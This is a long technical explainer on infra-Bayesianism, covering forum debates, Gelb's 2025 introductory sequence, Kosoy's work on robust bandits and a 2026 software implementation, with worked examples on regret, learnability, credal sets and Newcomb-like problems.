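A commenter asked why cancelling losses was less contrived than infinite reward. Using losses rather than rewards helps because an outcome to which the law gives no measure adds nothing to the total, and no loss is the best possible result, whereas no reward would be the worst. The two versions are only roughly equivalent, though Matolcsi calls them equivalent. If a wrong prediction has a 1 percent chance of being revealed, cancelling the losses in that case makes little difference in a single game, while an infinite reward would still outweigh any finite loss. Over thousands of games, the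 wrong prediction is almost certain to be revealed, and the losses then stop for good.

A reading group asked whether someone could trap an infra-Bayesian agent with a series of bets that it was sure to lose. Matolcsi was fairly confident that nobody could, because the agent plans for its whole life and may refuse both sides of a bet when it doesn't know the odds.

### The prize, and an argument about results

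*Result of the Bounty/Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes in the Language of Game Theory* (Wentworth, 2023) followed on 9 May. No entry had done exactly what Wentworth asked, but he gave Matolcsi 75 percent of the $1,480 pool. He called Matolcsi's post the best conceptual explanation he had seen and the only introduction that used a substantially different frame from the original. He held back the rest of the money mainly because the post never connects the ideas to the mathematics.

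Wentworth had also asked for the theory's main results, and Matolcsi had answered that he knew of hardly any. Kosoy pointed him to a summary of results and objected that the original article on physicalism does contain theorems. Matolcsi then distinguished internal results, which are about a theory's own concepts, from external ones, which answer questions people had already asked. Complex analysis has many elegant internal theorems, but it became important because it also helped prove the prime number theorem. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the rest as internal.

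Kosoy thought the distinction was less clear than that. She argued that if the original question is how to describe intelligent agents mathematically, a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents already addresses it. Her bandit results are toy models, but she thought they might be necessary steps towards stronger results, and that a strong enough regret bound would be good evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence.

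Both points are reasonable, but Matolcsi's is more useful to someone choosing what to study. A group of young researchers, who had evidently taken the theory for a working tool, had asked him whether it was already feasible to combine competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

### A rewrite for mathematicians

On 1 August another forum participant posted a redistillation of the sequence as a 28-page PDF that might have served as a minimal entry for the bounty. It takes the opposite approach to Matolcsi's post, requiring some decision theory, linear algebra, topology and a little measure theory, and reaching Lipschitz functionals on a metric space by Definition 2.2. Not having read the 2020 posts is supposed to be an advantage, because the PDF replaces much of their notation, with a dictionary between the two notations promised at the end.

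A reader suggested a correction to the formula in Definition 2.2. A longer exchange was about a prerequisite, that no reasonable measure can assign a size to every subset of the interval from 0 to 1. The PDF's writer tried to prove this by grouping numbers that differ by a rational number, which gives uncountably many groups, each countable. The writer argued that the groups can't all have size 0, because the whole interval would then have size 0.

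This is a mistake, because sizes have to add up only over countably many sets, and ordinary length does give each of these groups size 0. The standard proof picks one number from every group to form a set. Shifting that set by every fraction, wrapping around at the end of the interval, gives countably many copies that cover the interval without overlapping. If the copies all have the same size, their total size is 0 or infinite, never 1. The reader came close to this proof by suggesting sets whose members differ by irrational numbers.

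The proof also needs the assumption that shifting a set doesn't change its size, which the writer didn't list as a requirement. A distribution that puts all its probability on a single point can measure every subset. Beginners can skip the question if they work with finitely many outcomes, as adamShimi suggested in 2021.

### Keep, delete, maximize

Another reader of the PDF post, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, summarized infra-Bayesianism as keeping a convex set of probability distributions, deleting any that turn out to be impossible, and choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value under the remaining distributions. The reader suspected that this summary was wrong, as popular accounts of quantum computing are, but couldn't see why.

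The convex set and the maximin choice are right for a single hypothesis, but there is a problem with how the agent updates the distributions that remain. In the coin example, heads is possible in both COPY and REVERSE HEADS, so the agent deletes neither. If it then conditions each of them on heads, as most people would, it reaches the tie between "heads" and "tails" and loses its reason to follow the better plan.

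Nobody in the thread explained this. One participant offered a short pitch in which someone accepts a bet at 9 to 1 that it will rain and a bet at 1 to 3 that it won't, but refuses anything in between. These odds correspond to a chance of rain between 10 and 25 percent. The person who replied called the pitch approximately correct as motivation. The pitch leaves out updating, so it didn't answer the original question. Someone else asked for an explanation in very simple words, and the PDF's writer said that the foundations had since changed a good deal but offered to write up the motivation.

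The PDF post now directs such readers to the calculation exercises in *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*. The introduction's writer released it when it was about 80 percent finished and warned that the answers at the back might contain mistakes or gaps.

Here is an exercise of that kind, with invented numbers, in which an observation really does refute something. A lamp will turn red or green. Under hypothesis 1, the agent has no idea which, so the set contains "certainly red", "certainly green" and all their mixtures. Under hypothesis 2, the two colours are equally likely. Both hypotheses have weight 0.5. If the lamp turns green, the agent gets 0.3. If it turns red, the agent chooses between two options:

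- Option X pays 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2.
- Option Y pays 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2.

The lamp turns red. An agent that deletes "certainly green" and conditions the rest is left with "certainly red" as hypothesis 1. Red had a probability of 1 under that distribution and 0.5 under hypothesis 2, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. X is worth 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 and Y is worth 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.37, so the agent chooses X.

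The infra-Bayesian agent keeps "certainly green" as a pair with no measure and an offset of 0.3. Under hypothesis 1, a constant reward of 0 on red has a worst-case value of 0, and a constant reward of 1 has a worst-case value of only 0.3, because the lamp might have been green. The gap between these values is 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2. Dividing each gap by their sum, 0.8, gives the hypotheses new weights of 0.375 and 0.625.

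After rescaling, "certainly red" is the pair (3.33, 0) and "certainly green" is (0, 1). X and Y are therefore both worth 1 under hypothesis 1. Under hypothesis 2, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.5. In total, X is worth 0.375 and Y is worth 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.69, so the agent chooses Y.

We can check the answer by comparing the two plans before the lamp turns on.

| | Hypothesis 1, worst case | Hypothesis 2 | Weighted total |
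|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to choose X on red | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Plan to choose Y on red | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 | 0.35 |

Y was the better plan, so the infra-Bayesian agent stays with it, while the other agent abandons it. Someone looking at the red lamp might still ask why a green one should count. That question is harder to dismiss here than in the coin example, because "certainly green" is now known to be false. The answer is still that the agent wants to follow the plan that had the best guarantee, and under hypothesis 1 a bigger prize on red could never have raised that guarantee above 0.3.

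The reader's summary works if the agent deletes refuted hypotheses without conditioning the rest, so that it keeps its original weights and still values its whole plan, including the reward on green. Deleting "certainly green" then makes no difference, because the convex set still contains mixtures that are 99 percent or 99.9 percent green, which seeing red doesn't rule out. Their values come as close to 0.3 as we like, so the agent gets the totals in the table and chooses Y.

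## The 2025 sequence that replaced the original introduction

The opening post of the 2020 sequence now has a notice near the top from Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy. They advise against using the sequence as an introduction because its notation is obsolete and they did not optimize it for teaching. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb began it on a commission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and continued it at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy works.

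Gelb published the first three parts between May and August 2025 and has since added two more.

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Non-realizability, and a thought experiment called Dutch-booking Bayesians |
| 2 | Classical reinforcement learning theory |
| 3 | Credal sets, the worst-case decision rule and learnability |
| 4 | Decision processes in which credal sets replace the transition probabilities |
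| 5 | Newcomb's problem and its relatives, with belief objects that go beyond credal sets |

Separate posts contain the proofs for parts two, three and five, so a reader can follow the main line without them.

### Dutch-booking Bayesians

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb describes a betting game. Omega has two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and chooses which one to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet, and gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

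Bob is a Bayesian, so he has a joint probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice. He assumes his bet does not influence the true answer. Whatever he believes about how Omega chooses, once he hears the question he must give at least one of its answers a probability of one half or more. Betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so Bob always bets.

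But Bob would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. His real expected result is therefore 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 per round.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair in advance but lead to a sure loss. Bob's loss is only an expected one, because he still wins a quarter of the rounds. But a loss becomes more likely the longer he plays, and his chance of being ahead falls from about 8 percent after ten rounds to less than 1 in 100,000 after a hundred.

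Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all the joint distributions that Bob considered as her hypothesis, instead of choosing one, so Omega's choice may depend on the true answers in any way. Gelb calculates the worst case for betting yes on both questions, and the table adds the plan of betting on only one.

| Ingrid's plan | Omega's most damaging choice | Guarantee per round |
|---|---|---|
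| Bet on both questions | Ask one that she will get wrong, if there is one | −$0.475 |
| Bet on one question only | Ask it only when she will get it wrong | −$0.50 |
| Refuse both | Any | $0 |

Ingrid therefore refuses to bet and loses nothing.

She would do better still by choosing between yes and no with a coin that Omega can't predict. She would then be right half the time whatever Omega asked, which would guarantee her $0.05 per round. Gelb rules out such a coin only in the third part, which restricts agents to deterministic policies.

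Bob's losses also depend on his assumption about causes. A Bayesian who gave some probability to "whatever I bet, I lose three times out of four" would learn this and stop betting. Gelb mentions this possibility but says it requires Bob to believe in an odd causal structure. That structure is less odd for a reinforcement learner, whose hypotheses are rules for how observations respond to actions. So the thought experiment shows that a reasonable-looking prior can lead to steady losses, not that every Bayesian must suffer them. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't have to think of Omega's strategy beforehand.

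### Regret, traps and learnability

The second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the classical definitions that the third part then generalizes. Gelb counts losses, so lower numbers are better. If the loss at step t is ℓₜ, between 0 and 1, the total loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. The first ten steps have 65 percent of the total weight when γ is 0.9, and just under 10 percent when γ is 0.99. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1.

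A reader noted that this kind of loss depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. That probably excludes most people, who care about their children even when they can't observe them.

Gelb builds up to learnability in four definitions.

- The regret of a policy in an environment is its expected total loss there, minus the lowest expected total loss that any policy achieves there.
- The Bayesian regret of a policy is its average regret over the environments, weighted by the prior.
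- A trap is a state that keeps regret above some fixed positive amount, however patient the agent is.
- A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret in every environment of the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

Her example of a trap is HeavenHell, an environment devised by Marcus Hutter. If the agent's first action is "left", it goes to heaven and has a loss of 0 forever, and if its first action is "right", it goes to hell and has a loss of 1 forever. A second environment swaps the two directions. An agent that goes right with probability p has a regret of p in HeavenHell and 1 − p in the swapped version. These regrets add up to 1, so they can't both tend to zero, and the two environments are not learnable together, although each is learnable on its own.

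Gelb's example uses a prior that gives HeavenHell a probability of 0.4 and the swapped version 0.6. The best policy for this prior goes right, and its Bayesian regret is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Even the best policy for a prior can have high regret, because regret compares it with an agent that already knows which environment is real.

Regret only makes sense if a lowest expected loss exists. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves that it does, using the fact that distant steps hardly matter. With γ = 0.9, all the steps from 50 onwards have about half a percent of the total weight, so two policies that agree until then have nearly the same expected loss. The proof splits the remaining difference into three pieces and makes each smaller than a third of any chosen error. It uses some topology and measure theory, and Gelb recommends a standard textbook for each.

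The main result of the second part is that if a countable class of environments is learnable, the policies that are best for a non-dogmatic prior learn it. Gelb calls a prior non-dogmatic if it gives each environment in the class a positive probability.

Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to zero in every environment. Its Bayesian regret also tends to zero, because finitely many environments have nearly all the prior probability. The best policies for the prior have Bayesian regret at least as low. Their regret in any one environment is at most their Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability, so it tends to zero too.

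### The same definitions for credal sets

In the third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a "crisp causal law", which Kosoy and Appel used to call a belief function. It takes a policy and returns the credal set of distributions over infinite histories that a set of environments could produce. For example, if an action leads to an observation with probability 1/12 in one environment and with certainty in another, the law returns distributions that give the observation every probability from 1/12 to 1 after that action.

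Gelb gives a small example of what a credal set can express. Someone knows that William, Carl and Amalie each have at most two cats, that William has two, and that Carl doesn't have two, but knows nothing else about Amalie. For William, the credal set contains a single distribution. For Carl, it contains every distribution that gives two cats a probability of zero, and for Amalie it contains every distribution. A $1 ticket on "Carl does not have two cats" is worth $1, but a ticket on Amalie having two cats has no guaranteed value, and neither does a ticket on her not having two.

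The definitions of regret and learnability carry over if we replace the expected loss in an environment with the worst expected loss under a law:

Regret(π, Λ) = worst expected loss of π under Λ − lowest worst expected loss of any policy under Λ

Gelb calls the prior-weighted average of these regrets the infra-regret. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret that tends to zero under every law in the class. The theorem also carries over. If the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every law in it positive weight, the policies with the lowest prior-weighted worst-case loss learn the class. Gelb assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations and that the loss depends continuously on the history.

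In an invented example with two laws, a bird can press a red lever or a blue one. The blue lever always delivers half a portion of seeds, a loss of 0.5. The red lever delivers a full portion, 80 percent of a portion or nothing, which are losses of 0, 0.2 and 1. Under the "steady" law, the red lever always delivers either a full portion or 80 percent of one. Under the "open" law, Murphy can choose any of the three amounts at every step.

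| Plan | Worst loss, steady law | Worst loss, open law | Regret, steady law | Regret, open law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Red until it delivers nothing, then blue | 0.2 | 1 − 0.5γ | 0 | 0.5(1 − γ) |

Under the open law, Murphy does the most damage to the third plan by delivering nothing on the first press. The bird then has one bad step, which matters less and less as γ approaches 1. The third plan therefore learns both laws.

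Suppose the bird gives the steady law a prior weight of only 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the third plan has a weighted loss of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.515, so the bird prefers to always press blue, which has a loss of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the third plan's loss falls to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.505 = 0.4745, and the bird tries the red lever. No other plan beats the better of these two, and the switch between them happens at a γ of about 0.933. Below that value, the bird always presses blue and never learns whether the red lever is any good. Above it, the best policy for the prior has the regrets in the last row, as expected from the theorem.

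Traps can still prevent learning, as before. Suppose that under the open law an empty delivery also jams both levers forever. The bird can then lose all later reward by pressing the red lever once. If it waits to press the red lever until only a share r of the total weight remains, its regret is at least 0.5r under the open law and 0.3(1 − r) under the steady law. The larger of these two bounds is at least 0.1875 for every r, so the laws are no longer learnable together.

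The theorem doesn't show which classes are learnable, how fast they can be learned or how to compute the best policy. It also allows a different policy for each γ, so it doesn't guarantee a single policy that works for every γ.

### The argument over regret

One reader of the third part found its notion of regret strange because it has three layers: probabilities over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and probabilities within each member of a law. The reader asked what justifies assigning a probability to a law if the truth lies outside the hypotheses and the agent can't assign it a probability.

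The reply was that the class probably contains a law that describes the truth coarsely but still usefully. An agent could start with a prior over descriptions too complex to use and replace each with a simpler law that covers it, which would give it probabilities over laws. The prior also determines how much regret each law may have. If the infra-regret is 0.001, a law with a weight of 0.5 has a regret of at most 0.002, while a law with a weight of 0.01 could have a regret of up to 0.1. The looser limit suits complex laws, which are harder to learn.

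Another reader expected an infra-Bayesian to have Knightian uncertainty about the laws too, and to minimize worst-case regret across them. The theory allows this, and the person who replied noted that some of the research uses only worst-case regret. In the lever example, minimizing worst-case regret selects the third plan for a patient bird without a prior, but the bird must compare regrets, not losses. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case loss across the two laws is 0.505 for the third plan and 0.5 for always pressing blue, so a bird that minimized worst-case loss would never try the red lever.

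A reader also suggested giving credal sets a different role in the definition of regret. Someone objected that the proposed definition "doesn't address the issue of non-realizability at all". The reader agreed, having concentrated on the sets and forgotten what they were for.

One natural alternative compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment instead of with the law's guarantee. The lever example shows what can go wrong with this. For any deterministic plan under the open law, Murphy can make the red lever empty on the steps when the bird presses it and full on the steps when the bird presses blue. Someone who knew this timetable would press the opposite lever each time and lose 0.5 less per step. No deterministic plan can therefore bring its worst regret below 0.5, however patient the bird is. Secret coin tosses would lower this to 0.25 at best. By this standard,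 the open law is not learnable even on its own, and the agent again faces the classical problem of a class of environments too large to learn.

Gelb's definition avoids this, but it requires less of the agent. Suppose the red lever is empty once and would deliver full portions forever after. A bird following the third plan switches to blue and loses half a portion at every step, yet its regret under the open law is nearly zero. If the class also contained the law "the red lever is empty at most once", low regret would require the bird to try red again. How well this notion of regret handles non-realizability therefore depends on how informative the laws are, which was also the difficulty behind Matolcsi's 2023 criticism.

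### What the restriction to credal sets removes

Gelb says she uses credal sets instead of general infradistributions to keep the third part simple. Much of the theory remains, including the learning theorem. The agent still has a prior over sets and takes the worst case only within each one. Gelb defines this formally, while earlier introductions for beginners left it out or mentioned it only in passing.

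The a-measures disappear, along with the offsets and the update rule. Gelb doesn't point out this consequence, and the third part never discusses updating. The omission causes no errors there, because the agent chooses a complete plan, its policy, before the first observation. The bird's plan, for example, already specifies what to do after an empty delivery.

However, a reader who tries to recalculate halfway through will get stuck. Suppose the two laws have equal weight, and the bird presses the red lever and gets a full portion. Both laws allow this outcome any probability from 0 to 1, so Bayes' rule has no number to multiply the weights by. The 2020 rule instead multiplies each law's weight by how much the bird's guarantee could still vary on the observed branch, taking into account what Murphy could have done elsewhere. With γ = 0.99 and the third plan, this amount is 0.8 under the steady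 law and 0.495 under the open law, so the steady law's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. To calculate these amounts, the bird has to keep the off-history values, which a credal set can't store.

Readers also found smaller mistakes in the parts on reinforcement learning and credal sets. One concerned how to represent deterministic policies. A policy that starts with the red lever doesn't need instructions for what to do after starting with the blue one, so two complete lists of instructions that differ only there describe the same policy. Gelb had described the set of policies as a subset of all such lists, but equivalent lists should count as one policy. These corrections don't affect the main results.

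### Decision processes and predictors

The fourth part applies credal sets to Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. Gelb shows in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* that any environment fits this model if each complete history counts as a state, but that gives infinitely many states. The fourth part instead groups detailed states and uses a credal set to cover the differences within each group. Gelb calls the result a supra-MDP.

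In an example with invented numbers, a robot's battery is full, half full or flat. If the robot works for one step, the battery goes flat with probability 0.1 from full and 0.4 from half full. The robot can only tell whether the battery is charged or flat, so working with a charged battery leads to a flat one with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Recharging has a loss of 0.3 and keeps the battery charged, working has no loss, and a step with a flat battery has a loss of 1.

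With two steps left, we can find the best policy by working backwards. On the last step, a charged robot should work, which incurs no loss. On the step before, working has an expected loss of up to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and recharging has a loss of 0.3, so the robot recharges. A robot that knew its battery was full would work, with an expected loss of only 0.1. The coarse model misses this lower loss, but the calculation is simpler and its guarantee also holds in the detailed model.

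*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm for supra-MDPs with finitely many steps. With infinitely many steps and discounting, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Gelb also relates supra-MDPs to games in which Murphy is the second player, and presents the known bounds on regret.

The fifth part goes beyond credal sets. Its basic object is a contribution, a measure whose total may be less than 1. A set of contributions that meets certain conditions is a supracontribution. Because Gelb counts losses, the missing measure adds no loss, so the theory does not need infinite rewards in Newcomb's problem.

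Contributions also bring back offsets in a limited form. If reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution with a total of 0.25 has the same value as a measure with a total of 0.25 and an offset of 0.75. The offset always equals 1 minus the total. In the 2020 coin example, the update produced a measure with a total of 1 and an offset of 0.5, which breaks this rule, so contributions can't represent every updated belief.

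Gelb uses them for an agent that meets the same problem repeatedly, covering Newcomb's problem with opaque, transparent and noisy boxes, counterfactual mugging, and XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so their expected cost is $10,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, compared with $10,000 for someone who would refuse. An evidential agent pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but an infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Gelb ends with a theorem that relates the best policy in her model to the best policy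 in the original problem, provided that the problem is pseudocausal.

### Credal sets in the research papers

Gelb covers only credal sets, but beginners still learn a concept used in current research on learning, since Kosoy uses credal sets in her own work on bandits. A short section of her 2024 thesis offers another introduction to credal sets, using the Ellsberg urns, and readers can follow it without the preceding material on bandit algorithms.

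If the chance of drawing red lies between q and Q, a $100 bet on red is worth $100 × q and a $100 bet on black is worth $100 × (1 − Q). The two bets together are worth less than $100, and the shortfall, $100 × (Q − q), measures how much the agent doesn't know. In Gelb's version, at most 25 of the urn's 100 balls are red, so a bet on red is worth nothing, a bet on black is worth $75, and the shortfall is $25. The urn example illustrates sets and the worst case with hardly any mathematics, but it can't illustrate learning because it has only one hypothesis and one draw.

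Another of Kosoy's examples adds learning. Every month, a doctor chooses doses of several medicines for a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies have produced a formula for the first symptom that contains one unknown number for each patient. The second symptom follows no known pattern. The chance of the third depends on the doses, which of the other two symptoms are present, and further unknown numbers. Each hypothesis assigns values to the unknown numbers but leaves the second symptom Knightian. As in the traffic example, total regret relative to the best guarantee for that patient grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds (here, months).

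The thesis doesn't show that a computer could carry out the learning in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) address this question in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, where "robust bandits" is a newer name for the same kind of problem. For a special case, they give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T. They also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them.

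In the special case, options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and a hypothesis is a list of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome. Murphy can choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The solutions must not come too close to only touching the edge of the outcome ball, because small errors would then matter too much. For example, a line at distance 1 from the centre of a disc of radius 1 touches it at a single point, but moving the line inwards by 0.01 makes it cross the disc along a segment about 0.28 long.

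Kosoy and Pathak first present a simpler algorithm that shows how the learning works. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of option and average outcome that it considers possible. It chooses the option with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, repeats it for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. The learner first tries any option that has no possible outcomes in the ellipsoid yet.

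Enlargements are rare because their number grows only logarithmically with n. Averaging over a block of n rounds reduces the noise to about 1/√n per round, so total regret is roughly n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, the two terms are equal at a block length of 10,000, which gives a regret of about 20,000. By the same rough estimate, the better algorithm has a regret of √T, or 1,000.

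The learner may never discover all the outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, but it can ignore those Murphy never uses without increasing its regret. The learner also never updates an infradistribution, because it records what it has learned in the ellipsoid and Murphy's choice in one round doesn't restrict the hypothesis in the next.

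## The 2026 software implementation on small problems

Kosoy and Pathak describe their bandit algorithm in formulas and prove how fast it learns. In May 2026, twelve participants in a mentoring programme and their mentor published a program that acts as an infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues call it the first proof-of-concept implementation for problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which one round doesn't affect the next.

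The programme, SPAR, pairs mentors with people who want to work on AI safety and does not require research experience. Paul Rapoport, who trained as a geometric group theorist, led the project. The group had about 30 scholars, according to the MATS staff biography *Lorxus Rapoport*.

Rapoport had written about the idea the previous November in a blog post, *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025). The post complains that leading researchers on the theory were "bizarrely uninterested" in implementing it and preferred to prove regret bounds. They may have had other reasons. In a forum discussion about competing with large language models, one of the theory's developers said that the theory of agents had to come first, and declined to speculate in public about rough implementations because spreading such ideas could be dangerous.

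### What the program stores

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, so a program can't list them all. Aryal and colleagues keep only those that can determine a worst case, which they call the extremal minimal points. These are the corners of the set, and they describe it much as a polygon's corners describe the polygon.

The pairs (2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) from the one-outcome graph show why this is enough. The pair halfway between them, (1.25, 0.25), gives a value of 0.25 for a reward of 0 and 1.5 for a reward of 1. The lower of the two original pairs' values is 0 for the first reward and 1 for the second. A mixture's value always lies between the values of the pairs being mixed, so Murphy never needs the mixture and the program can store only the two corners.

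The corners are also enough after an observation. The raw update restricts each measure and adds the off-history value to its offset. Both operations preserve straight lines, so updating the corners updates every mixture of them without creating new corners. For the 2020 coin example, the program would have to update only COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

The code has separate functions for combining hypotheses with and without weights. The bet from the first section shows what each function does. The chance of winning ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and from 0 to 1 under hypothesis 2, so each hypothesis has two corners.

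- The weighted function, `mix`, takes one corner from each hypothesis and averages them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the four results are 0.54, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.82. The worst is 0.54, so the agent prefers the bet to a sure 0.5.
- The unweighted function, `mixKU`, puts all four corners in one list. The worst is 0, so the agent refuses the bet.

Anyone who uses the program has to choose between these functions, which makes it hard to overlook a distinction that several prose introductions leave out. The choice also affects the cost. Ten hypotheses with two corners each make a list of 20 if the user pools them, but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations if the user mixes them with weights. (For a single decision, a program could avoid the combinations by finding each hypothesis's worst corner separately and averaging the results.)

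The program also needs a short way to record the past. A hundred pulls of a lever that either gives a reward or doesn't can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of results. If the pulls are independent, the order doesn't matter, so the program stores only the number of pulls and the number of rewards. This shortcut depends on the type of problem, so each type needs its own "world model". Aryal and colleagues describe one for bandits and one for problems like Newcomb's.

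In each round, the agent computes the lower expectation of each candidate policy and follows the one with the highest. The candidates include random policies, which Kosoy and Appel excluded in 2020.

### Agreement with Bayes

Aryal and colleagues tested whether the program reduces to an ordinary Bayesian agent when it should. They gave both agents the same list of possible payout rates for two levers, or "arms". The infra-Bayesian agent held the whole list in a single a-measure, so Murphy had nothing to choose between. They ran both agents with the same random seeds in four environments, and the regret curves and action probabilities were identical.

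This check would probably have revealed a mistake in the rescaling step, but it does not test the new parts of the update. With a single a-measure, rescaling subtracts the whole offset, so the program could calculate off-history values wrongly and still pass.

### Two arms with unknown odds

The next test has real Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.7], and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. The probabilities are reset within these ranges before every round, by a method the agent knows nothing about. Arm 1 guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.3 and arm 2 guarantees at least 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2.

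The agent keeps doing so even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive to lower its odds once the agent switches. Their argument holds for the hypothesis they gave the agent, which allows the odds to change in any pattern over time. An agent with a prior over both that hypothesis and one of fixed odds could learn from those thousand rounds.

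Each Bayesian rival in this test is certain of one corner of the permitted region. One that is certain arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4 pulls arm 1, and no evidence can change its beliefs because it gives every other possibility a prior of zero. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that other classical agents are possible. With a uniform prior over the region, the average probability of a payout is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so a Bayesian would pull arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. They argue that the ranges alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can use the ranges directly.

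They report that the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret, measured against someone who knows the true odds. Readers can work out the figures by hand from the ranges. An agent that pulls arm 2 has the most regret when the odds are 0.7 and 0.4, and an agent that pulls arm 1 has the most when they are 0.3 and 0.8. The last row of the table adds a policy that the paper does not discuss.

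| Policy | Guaranteed reward per round | Highest expected regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| Arm 2 with probability 5/8, otherwise arm 1 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

The random policy has a lower worst-case regret than always pulling arm 2, but it guarantees less reward. The infra-Bayesian agent maximizes guaranteed reward. As a result, it beats the rival on arm 1 by the measure Aryal and colleagues report, although it does not try to minimize that measure.

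### Newcomb's problem with known payoffs

In the program's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent one-boxes with a probability p of its choice. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does.

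The agent gets $10 times this probability, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The reward rises with p if 20α > 11, or α > 0.55. Above that accuracy, always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10α, while below it, always two-boxing is best and earns 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy.

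Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the way predictions depend on p, and say it has nothing left to learn. The agent only has to evaluate the formula for each candidate p and pick the one with the highest result. The program feeds the policy directly into the belief, so it needs neither a set of environments with policies written into them nor the Nirvana trick. There is no Knightian uncertainty, so the worst case equals the expected value.

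They write that an evidential agent would also one-box, but that the infra-Bayesian agent does so "for the correct reason". The test can't show this difference in reasons, because both agents act the same way. Noisy transparent Newcomb or counterfactual mugging would separate them. The test also provides little evidence about Rapoport's admittedly loose conjecture, in the blog post, that infra-Bayesianism suits such puzzles because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Doing a calculation and discarding the result might then differ from never doing it. Nothing in this version of the problem depends on probabilities adding up to less than 1.

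A comparison with an agent that learns would have been more informative. Aryal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that estimate a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, in which every action is the best one given the policy itself. Suppose α is 0.9. If the agent always one-boxes, the opaque box is full 90 percent of the time, so one-boxing earns $9 on average and switching once to two-boxing would earn $10. Always one-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, and a learner of this kind can't settle on it. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because it earns $2 on average and switching once to one-boxing would earn $1. Such a learner can do well if the predictor foresees the action itself, because one-boxing and a full box then go together, but here the predictor sees only p. The paper doesn't report running such a learner.

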